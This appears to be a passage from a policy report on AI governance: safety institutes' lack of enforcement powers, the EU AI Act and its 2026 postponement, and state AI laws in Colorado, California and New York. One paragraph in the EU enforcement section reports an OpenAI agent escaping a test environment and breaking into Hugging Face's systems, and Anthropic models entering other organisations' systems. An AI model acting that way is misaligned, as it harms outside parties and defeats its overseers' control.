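The Act hasn't faced a hard test yet. South Korea changed president in June 2025, but the new president's party had supported the Act, so the institute did not face a hostile government. The institute also can't punish anyone, because the ministry enforces the Act. The ministry can impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but has promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

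### Few institutes can act on what they find

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of the EU and 19 countries, including the UK, South Korea, Japan and Canada. It leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Of the nine bodies it classifies as dedicated AI regulators, five had no enforcement powers: the institutes of the UK, Canada, Germany, India and Australia.

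They then widened the count to every named safety or evaluation institute, adding those of Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France. None of these had enforcement powers either. Of the eleven jurisdictions with some kind of evaluation body, only the EU has one, the European AI Office, that can act on its own findings.

The rules on testing are similarly weak. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, but only six were in binding law. Ninety provided for self-assessment by companies or other organisations. Most provisions that named a kind of test did not define a failing result. Only the EU's code of practice and the UK institute's published approach included testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which matters for biological weapons.

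Their paper is a working draft, and it is inconsistent about South Korea. The abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but the analysis counts Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty. Article 30 requires developers of "high-impact" AI to make an effort to obtain certification in advance, so whether it qualifies depends on whether a duty to try is binding. The finding about the institutes does not depend on how Article 30 is classified.

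An institute without powers can still be useful, because companies may fix flaws that testers show them and governments learn what new models can do. But Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard of accountability under which someone must be able to observe what a company does, make it justify its conduct to a competent body, and impose consequences if the conduct is unsatisfactory. The institutes can help with observation if companies let them, but they cannot force a company to explain itself or to delay a release.

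Canada's institute has also dropped the word "safety" from its name. So has the network of national institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, whose new name refers to "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The three national institutes belong to different governments, so Trump's election cannot explain all of these changes. Many governments seem to have become less comfortable with the word in 2025, and most of their institutes had no statute requiring them to keep it.

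### Whether a statute would have done better

Critics of founding a body by announcement can point to how easily the American institute lost some of its aims. If a statute had required it to study emerging risks and publish its results, Lutnick would have had to ask Congress to change the law or leave a legal duty undone. Under the same president, the CFPB's complaint line is still running because a judge could point to a clause that required one. Members of Congress had no such clause to cite when they asked why the AI centre had stopped publishing its test results.

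Supporters of the looser arrangement have better evidence on the testing itself. In June 2026 a former Conservative minister, who opposed a single AI regulator, praised the UK institute in the Lords as one "which we set up and the current Government have retained" (Hansard). In the United States, testing continued under a much more hostile new government and spread to more companies. Lutnick could keep the parts he wanted and drop the rest without a fight. If a statute had tied the testing to the work on discrimination, he might have tried to close the whole institute, as the administration tried to close the CFPB.

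But the testing may have survived for other reasons. It costs very little, and defence and intelligence agencies want the results. The companies don't seem to mind it, and OpenAI has asked for the centre to get more money and support. Lenders fought the CFPB because it could fine them, but the centre has never been able to fine anyone or block a release. A body with those powers might not have survived the change of government, with or without a statute. The British case adds little evidence, because Labour never opposed the institute.

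The new government kept the work it valued. Work on weapons and cyberattacks grew, while work that mattered mainly to civil rights groups and the wider public disappeared from the list. This fits McCubbins and colleagues' argument that groups keep their influence over an agency through the procedures its founders give them. Civil society organisations took part in the institute's early work, but they had no right to be consulted or to sue, so Lutnick could leave them out.

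The events of 2026 weakened the case for flexibility. The freedom that let testing continue in 2025 also let the administration stop the public reports and plan to move senior staff to the White House. A statute might not have prevented all of this, because Congress could no longer protect the centre's director from dismissal, and even a legal duty to publish might produce thin or late reports. But a statute would give researchers and members of Congress something specific to enforce.

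An institute's testing methods have to change quickly as models improve, but its aims do not. The UK's embryo law fixes its main limit and leaves much of the detail to the regulator, the HFEA. The Korean Act similarly sets out the purpose and subjects of its AI safety institute but leaves the choice of tests to the institute's researchers. Bills in Congress would put the American centre into law, but a bill that only copied the centre's 2025 tasks would fix its role as industry's point of contact without requiring any company to submit a model for testing.

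## The EU AI Act and the AI Office: duties postponed before they applied

Unlike the safety institutes, the European AI Office can order a company to fix a model and fine the company if it refuses. The EU's AI Act, which took more than three years to write and came into force in August 2024, gives the Office this power. In July 2026, six days before the Act's main duties on high-risk AI were due to apply, the EU postponed them by 16 months. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stayed on schedule, although legislators had added them late and in a hurry.

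### General-purpose models enter the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, after a public consultation that drew more than 1,200 replies. The draft regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and applied most of its duties to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group was systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The second was safety components in products EU law already regulated, such as lifts and medical devices. A model that could both write poems and screen job applicants did not fit this scheme, because its developer had not chosen a use for it.

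Governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. Slovenia, which chaired the member states' talks in late 2021, suggested leaving the developers of general-purpose systems largely outside the law. France, which was chairing the talks the following spring, proposed duties for these developers. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states' Council agreed a position that would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems once the Commission had worked out the details.

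ChatGPT had more influence on the European Parliament. In June 2023 its members voted 499 to 28 for a text with separate duties for "foundation models", including identifying and reducing risks.

That November, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for these models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France wanted to protect Mistral, a start-up whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had a smaller developer, Aleph Alpha. Both companies argued that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American technology.

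Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks over three days. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The three governments got a code of practice, but as a way to meet binding duties rather than a replacement for them.

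Lawmakers hurried largely because of the European elections in June 2024. Without a deal by early that year, a new Parliament and Commission would have inherited the bill and might have reopened it. After "fierce negotiations" (Munch, 2024, *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*), member states' representatives approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46.

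### Who asked for which clause

The table compares what the main groups wanted with what the Act contains. It can't show why negotiators agreed, because several groups often lobbied for similar outcomes.

| Subject | What groups wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft: duties on whoever puts a model to a high-risk use | Duties on developers as well |
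| Self-regulation | Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments: codes without penalties | Binding duties, a code to help meet them, and lighter rules for many open models |
| Training data | Publishers and musicians: disclosure of copyrighted works | A public summary of the data |
| Live facial recognition | Civil society groups: a full ban. Governments: freedom for the police | A ban with exceptions for the police |
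| Effects on rights | Civil society groups: an assessment by every user of high-risk AI | An assessment by public bodies and some companies |
| Listed high-risk uses | Companies: exemptions for minor tasks. More than 100 civil society groups: no exemptions | Companies may exempt a system but must register it |

Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, which made its argument about European independence look weaker. Some members of Parliament asked whether large American companies had benefited from Mistral's lobbying.

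### An office inside the Commission

Parliament wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but negotiators reduced it to a part of the Commission. The office's degree of autonomy was still a sensitive question within the Commission, according to *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a report by the news site Euractiv reposted by hackadayblog.

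The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* created the office before either Parliament or the member states had approved the Act. It put the office in the Commission's digital policy department, made it subject to that department's yearly plan, and staffed it largely by moving people who already worked in the department.

The Act then gave the office its tasks, but it defines "AI Office" as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission could therefore rename or reorganise the office with another decision, much as the US Commerce Department renamed its institute. It could not remove the enforcement duties this way, because they are in the Act.

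The decision also gave the office a dual mandate, like the Atomic Energy Commission's. Besides enforcing the Act, the office must "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" and contribute to economic growth.

Much of what companies must do in practice comes from texts below the Act.

| Layer | Content | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Bans, main duties and maximum fines | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the Council must both agree |
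| Delegated acts | The computing threshold and the list of high-risk uses, among other details | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months |
| Technical standards | Detailed ways to meet the high-risk duties | European standards bodies write them; the Commission decides whether they count in law |
| Code of practice | Detailed ways to meet the duties on general-purpose models | Outside experts draft it; the Commission judges whether it is adequate |

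Parliament or the Council can also take back the power to make delegated acts at any time. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching duty. The standards are voluntary, but without them a company has to work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" requires.

The code of practice carries less legal weight. The AI Office appointed independent experts to write it, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The experts finished it in July 2025, about two months late. Most leading developers signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duties and show how it does so.

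### From proposal to postponement

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed a pause for the high-risk duties, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

Under the first version, the high-risk duties would apply some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Legislators replaced this with fixed dates, so the Commission cannot bring the duties forward or delay them by itself.

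Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but missed that date because, Mondaq reports, they disagreed about products that EU safety law already covers. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the final vote on 16 June. The Council agreed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, about a week before the duties on listed uses would have started to apply. The process took eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

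The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final form of the AI part of the package, made these changes.

| Duty | Original date | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2026 |
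| National schemes for supervised testing | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Dropped from most of the Act; matching rules due under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Ensuring that staff understand AI | 2 February 2025 | Weakened to supporting their learning |
| Registering systems that companies exempt from the high-risk list | 2 August 2026 | Kept, with fewer details |
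| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Kept |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Kept |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | Added from 2 December 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus package weakened the staff training duty, which had applied to companies since February 2025. Under the new wording, they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, is therefore wrong to claim that the package rolled back nothing already in force.

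Postponing the duties can leave some systems permanently exempt, even if the date never moves again. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. For example, a tool for screening job applicants that launches in November 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from its first sale under the original dates. Now the company can keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting them. Software changes often, so many systems will eventually lose the exemption, but companies can argue about which changes are "significant". Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

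The Omnibus also created a new way to narrow duties. By August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit some high-risk requirements where product safety law already gives equal protection. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection, but the Commission will be the first to judge whether they do, and Parliament or the Council would have to object to stop an act from taking effect.

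The package also imposed a new restriction on companies, a ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes. It followed a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on time, with a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

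The AI Office also gained sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect offices, copy records and impose daily penalties until a company cooperates.

### Enforcement against model developers

The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and depended on them for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered to let the Commission examine a new cybersecurity model.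 Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with its Mythos model. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission would ensure it had access, if needed, once the office's powers began.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrections and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The office has also opened channels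 for complaints and whistleblowers.

In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Euronext. In October the AI Office asked them for more information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

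Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, but Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the Commission has only asked for information and has not found a breach. It is also unclear whether the Act applies. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and several legal experts think this exclusion covers the July incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act does apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the courts disagree, the office will have little power over models before release, when some of the most serious known incidents have happened.

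The office is also short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office. Even if all 38 joined that unit, it would have 74 people, while a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Lawfare cites, recommends at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

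According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcement against leading developers is politically fragile. The delays have not affected the main duties on those developers. His claim about enforcement remains untested, because the Commission had not fined any of them under the Act by early December 2026.

### Three explanations for the postponement

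The Commission says the duties were postponed because companies could not reasonably comply without standards. It had asked the European standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the high-risk duties. According to the Omnibus, which cites both delays, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the Act's operation depends on the completion of standards.

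The treatment of general-purpose models supports this explanation. Legislators kept the duties for these models, whose developers had a finished code of practice and a single supervisory authority in Brussels. The same legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which had neither a finished code nor a single authority.

Critics reply that the Commission and the member states helped cause the delay that they then cited as a reason for postponement. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Act also let it write "common specifications" to replace late standards, but it asked for more time instead. People whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan must wait longer for protection. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had already attacked the wider Omnibus, which also covered data protection, as a historic rollback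 of digital rights.

Late standards can't explain every change in the package. The Omnibus reduced companies' duties to train their staff and to fill in a registration form, though neither required a technical standard. It also exempted machinery from most of the Act, a change that does not appear in the title of the Commission's original proposal.

Pressure from industry explains these changes better. The Commission knew in July 2025 that the standards were late and still refused a pause. In the following months Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for a delay to the high-risk rules, and several governments also wanted one. This does not prove that lobbying changed the Commission's mind, since the standards bodies fell further behind over the same period. But it helps explain why a problem with standards led to a broader reduction in companies' obligations.

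American pressure is a weaker explanation for the delay. The Trump administration had criticised European technology rules since early 2025 and threatened tariffs over them. If its objections had decided the outcome, we would expect the EU to have postponed the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies. Those duties stayed in place, and European manufacturers, banks and employers gained a good deal from the delay to the duties on high-risk systems. American pressure may still affect how willingly the Commission imposes fines.

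Hasty drafting is also a poor explanation for the delay, at least in its simple form. Legislators wrote most of the final rules for general-purpose models in the last weeks of 2023, and those rules applied on time. The high-risk rules, which were postponed, had been in progress since 2021. The timetable was probably the rushed part of the final deal that caused trouble, because it gave standards bodies, 27 governments and thousands of companies two years to prepare for most of the Act. The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a "safety component" because the original could have covered too many products. Slower drafting might have prevented this problem, although the definition had been through three years of negotiation.

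Late standards are therefore the best explanation for some delay, and pressure from European industry is the best explanation for much of the rest of the package. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, the Commission's explanation will be much harder to believe. If the standards are late again, the Commission could make the same argument for delay, and company experts sit on the committees that write the standards.

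### Whether the office is independent enough

The AI Office could not have opposed the postponement publicly, because it is part of the European Commission, which proposed it. The EU's independent data protection authorities were free to object to the bill, and in January 2026 they opposed its plans to abolish the registration duty and to stop requiring companies to train their staff. The final law kept both duties in a weaker form. Members of Parliament wanted this too, so the authorities may not have been decisive, but they made an expert objection public while the bill could still change.

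The Commission also has interests that could conflict with enforcement. It negotiates trade with the United States, whose government objects to fines on American companies, and it wants more investment in European AI. The officials who run the AI Office have no fixed terms or protection from removal like those of an American commissioner.

There are good arguments, however, for keeping the AI Office inside the Commission. EU case law limits how much discretion the institutions can give a separate agency, so an independent office might have had weaker powers. Commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, and the Commission has long experience of fining large companies. In December 2025 the department that houses the AI Office fined X €120 million under a different law, despite American protests. An independent agency also could not have stopped Parliament and the Council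 from changing the dates.

Funding may matter more than the office's place in the organisation. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so a court would struggle to enforce this requirement. The EU's next seven-year budget starts in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties on listed uses are due to apply.

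## Colorado, California and New York: state AI laws rewritten between proposal and enforcement

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before companies had to comply with it. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have regulated the most powerful models, and New York's governor signed one only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. All three states now have narrower laws than their legislatures first passed, and so far companies have to comply only with California's.

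### Colorado's first Act

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced his bill on 10 April 2024. The legislature passed it four weeks later, on the last day of its session, with a House vote of 41 to 22. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the process "rushed".

The bill's ideas were older than that timetable suggests. Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces them to a group of about 30 state lawmakers organised by a think tank, the Future of Privacy Forum. Rodriguez said a Connecticut bill had influenced his. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the text originated in model legislation written by Workday, which sells hiring software. Workday replied that it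 had talked to lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Its ideas may have reached Colorado indirectly, but neither account shows which clauses came from a company.

The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the developers of these systems and the deployers who used them had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, whether intended or not. The law would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it assessed the system's impact, reviewed the system every year and reported any discrimination it found to the attorney general, among other steps.

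Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed the Act on 17 May. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports that he did so "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in February 2026. He had told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because the delay left time for changes. The delay probably helped secure his signature, but it also gave opponents more than 20 months to seek changes to the law before anyone had used a right under it.

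A week after Polis signed the Act, trade associations complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that most of their concerns "remain unaddressed". In June, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised businesses a narrower law. Polis later supported a federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as the privacy group EPIC notes.

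### How Colorado negotiated the replacement

State Senator Rodriguez led a task force to fix Colorado's AI Act but dropped his amending bill in 2025 because few participants backed it. Governor Polis then called a special session that August. In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon counted four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists.

The sponsors announced a deal, but it soon collapsed. Much of the dispute was over joint and several liability, which would have let a victim recover the whole loss from either the developer or the deployer. According to Kiowa County Press, Rodriguez told the Senate that consumer groups, educators, labour and business had reached a compromise, but the technology industry had rejected it overnight. But The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that both business and technology leaders opposed the deal.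 Legislators settled for delaying the law's start to 30 June 2026. Brianna Titone, one of the original sponsors, took her name off the bill and told The Colorado Sun (2025) that big technology companies "do not want any liability".

In October Polis gathered a smaller group that met in private. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes business and technology groups as often opposing civil rights and labour groups. Hospitals and school districts also had representatives, according to MeriTalk. The group announced a unanimous agreement in March 2026.

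Under the new plan, courts would divide fault between developer and deployer based on what each had done, and a developer would not be liable if a deployer used its system in a way the developer had not intended. Loren Furman, who took part as head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, was particularly pleased with these terms and with the lack of any new right for individuals to sue. The 2024 Act had already left enforcement to the attorney general alone, so on private lawsuits business mainly kept what it had.

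The liability clause is the best-documented case of industry influence in Colorado. Companies publicly helped block one version and then got one they preferred. The group met in private, so it is harder to say who obtained the other changes.

Legislators also altered the agreement before passing it. The group had proposed giving companies 90 days to correct a violation. The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), allows 60 days and lets the attorney general skip this period for knowing or repeated violations. The group's plan did not regulate contracts between developers and deployers, but the law voids most clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

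Nobody spoke against the bill at its Senate committee hearing on 5 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the Colorado Technology Association, the American Civil Liberties Union and the state's hospital association among the supporters. The Chamber of Commerce, two labour groups and Consumer Reports asked for amendments. The House approved the bill by 57 votes to 6 (PPC Land, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez called it a bill that "nobody's thrilled with, but everyone can live with", according to Wilson's *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year* (2026).

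### What Colorado removed and kept

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessments and yearly reviews | Part of showing reasonable care | Removed |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | Required | Removed |
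| Notice that AI will influence a decision | Required | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Correcting wrong personal data | Required | Kept |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If "technically feasible" | To the extent "commercially reasonable" |
| Who can enforce | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix a violation; this grace period ends in 2030 |

The law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that Colorado has removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. The 2024 Act would have given the bank a strong reason to look for that pattern before and during use. Under the replacement, the bank must explain a rejection within 30 days and the applicant can ask for a human review, but one applicant can't see a pattern across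 thousands of decisions. Existing discrimination laws still apply to the bank, and the new law confirms that developers can be liable under them too.

The replacement is stronger than the 2024 Act in some ways. The human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply accept the software's answer. The 2024 Act treated banks as compliant if regulators already examined their use of AI under suitable rules. The replacement has no such general exemption, although a lender can often rely on the notices it already sends under federal law. But the replacement exempts many health care organisations from most of its duties, except when they make employment decisions.

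The attorney general must write detailed rules by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers banks, insurers, employers and schools across a state. The attorney general must consult consumer advocates, developers, deployers and other regulators on the rules. McCubbins and colleagues would expect this, since it gives groups from the negotiation a formal role in the rulemaking. Labour groups also took part in the negotiation, but the consultation clause does not name them.

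### Colorado's law in court

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act, claiming that it violates free speech, due process, equal protection and the constitutional clause on trade between states, according to HR Dive. The Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the Act unlawfully required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. xAI's complaint also quoted with approval the reservations in Polis's 2024 signing statement, News From The States reports, so the statement gave the law's opponents a useful argument.

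On 27 April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court decides whether to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado had jointly asked for a pause in the case. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado's promise not to enforce the law also covers any replacement, and that xAI has 28 days after the attorney general finishes the rules to ask for an injunction. The new law could therefore take effect on 1 January and remain unenforced for months, although Weiser, who made the promise, leaves office days after that date.

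The governor's group had agreed on the main terms of the replacement in March, before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit did not produce them. Colorado was also already revising its Act before President Trump's executive order of December 2025, as LexBlog points out, so the federal campaign against state AI laws did not start the process. Pressure from Washington may have made legislators keener to finish.

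### California's lost regulator

In February 2024, two months before Rodriguez introduced his bill, State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have created a regulator for frontier AI, the Frontier Model Division, within California's technology department. The division would have issued guidance, advised the attorney general on possible violations and charged developers fees to cover its costs. Developers would have certified their compliance to the division every year. Advocacy groups concerned about catastrophic risks from AI sponsored the bill.

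Legislators reduced this division in stages. By July they had placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. That month Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering its support if he made changes, including removing the division and concentrating enforcement on companies whose carelessness had led to a catastrophe. In August an Assembly committee abolished the division, enlarged the board to nine members and gave it the remaining work, such as approving changes to the definition of a covered model. The attorney general could also no longer seek penalties unless a model had caused harm or was about to.

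Wiener said he had accepted many, but not all, of Anthropic's requests. This is unusually clear evidence of a company's influence, because the request, the amendment and the sponsor's explanation are all public. Other companies and researchers had also criticised the division, however, so it does not show that Anthropic alone was responsible.

Despite these concessions, OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, though Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that SB 1047 set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether anyone used it in high-risk settings. Shrinking the regulator did not address this objection.

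Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to advise him on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and independent assessment of models, but did not endorse a particular bill. The following month Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to include several of these ideas, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

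| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New supervisory body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Preventing catastrophe | Reasonable care; no release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutting a model down | Developers must be able to do so | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
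| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 53 kept protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster, but it replaced the duty to prevent harm with a duty to publish a framework for preventing it. Developers report incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can break the law by ignoring its own framework, but it has a good deal of freedom to decide how demanding that framework is.

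An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in September 2025, around the time Anthropic endorsed the bill, although the experts' report had supported outside assessment. The timing is consistent with a bargain with industry but does not prove there was one.

### Audit rules and new proposals in California

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, which brought audits back in a different form. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 tells the Government Operations Agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

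Industry was divided over both laws. OpenAI supported them, but the Business Software Alliance, which had criticised the failed deal in Colorado, opposed them because California would have its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing.

Both laws apply to audits that a company needs in order to comply with state law. SB 53 does not require an audit, so California has started to regulate frontier AI auditors before requiring frontier developers to hire them. If a later legislature adds that requirement, the auditors and their professional standards may already be in place, and the auditors would have a commercial interest in keeping the requirement.

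In November California published recommendations for much broader legislation. Varona (2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. These proposals are closer to the regulator that Wiener proposed in 2024 than to SB 53. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue them.

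### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, was stricter than SB 53 in several respects. Technology companies lobbied against it, partly because they wanted the same rules in every state.

A New York governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it, so governors often sign in return for a promise that legislators will amend the bill in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the bill's June text with language from California's law. In December 2025 she reached an agreement with the sponsors and signed the June version. The legislature passed the agreed amendments early in 2026.

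| Subject | Text passed in June 2025 and signed in December | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Dangerous models | No release if a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban; developers publish and follow a safety framework |
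| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New office | None | Created in the Department of Financial Services |

SB 53's influence is well documented because Hochul openly wanted to build on California's framework. Lobbying may explain why she preferred that model and why the penalties fell by 90%, but she also had her own reason to avoid conflicting state rules, and the evidence does not show how much each mattered. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a regulator, which their bill had lacked.

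### DIGIT and the attorney general's unit

The new regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers and charges them for most of the cost. The amended Act lets it similarly recover DIGIT's costs from large frontier developers, so DIGIT will depend less on the legislature's yearly decisions than Colorado's 0.4 of an employee does. But the governor chooses the department's head, subject to the state Senate's approval, and a later governor could choose someone who wants DIGIT to do little.

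Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. They must also keep their filings on ownership and other business information up to date, which SB 53 does not require, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The Paypers (2026) reports that the state has opened an online registration portal, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that failed to register.

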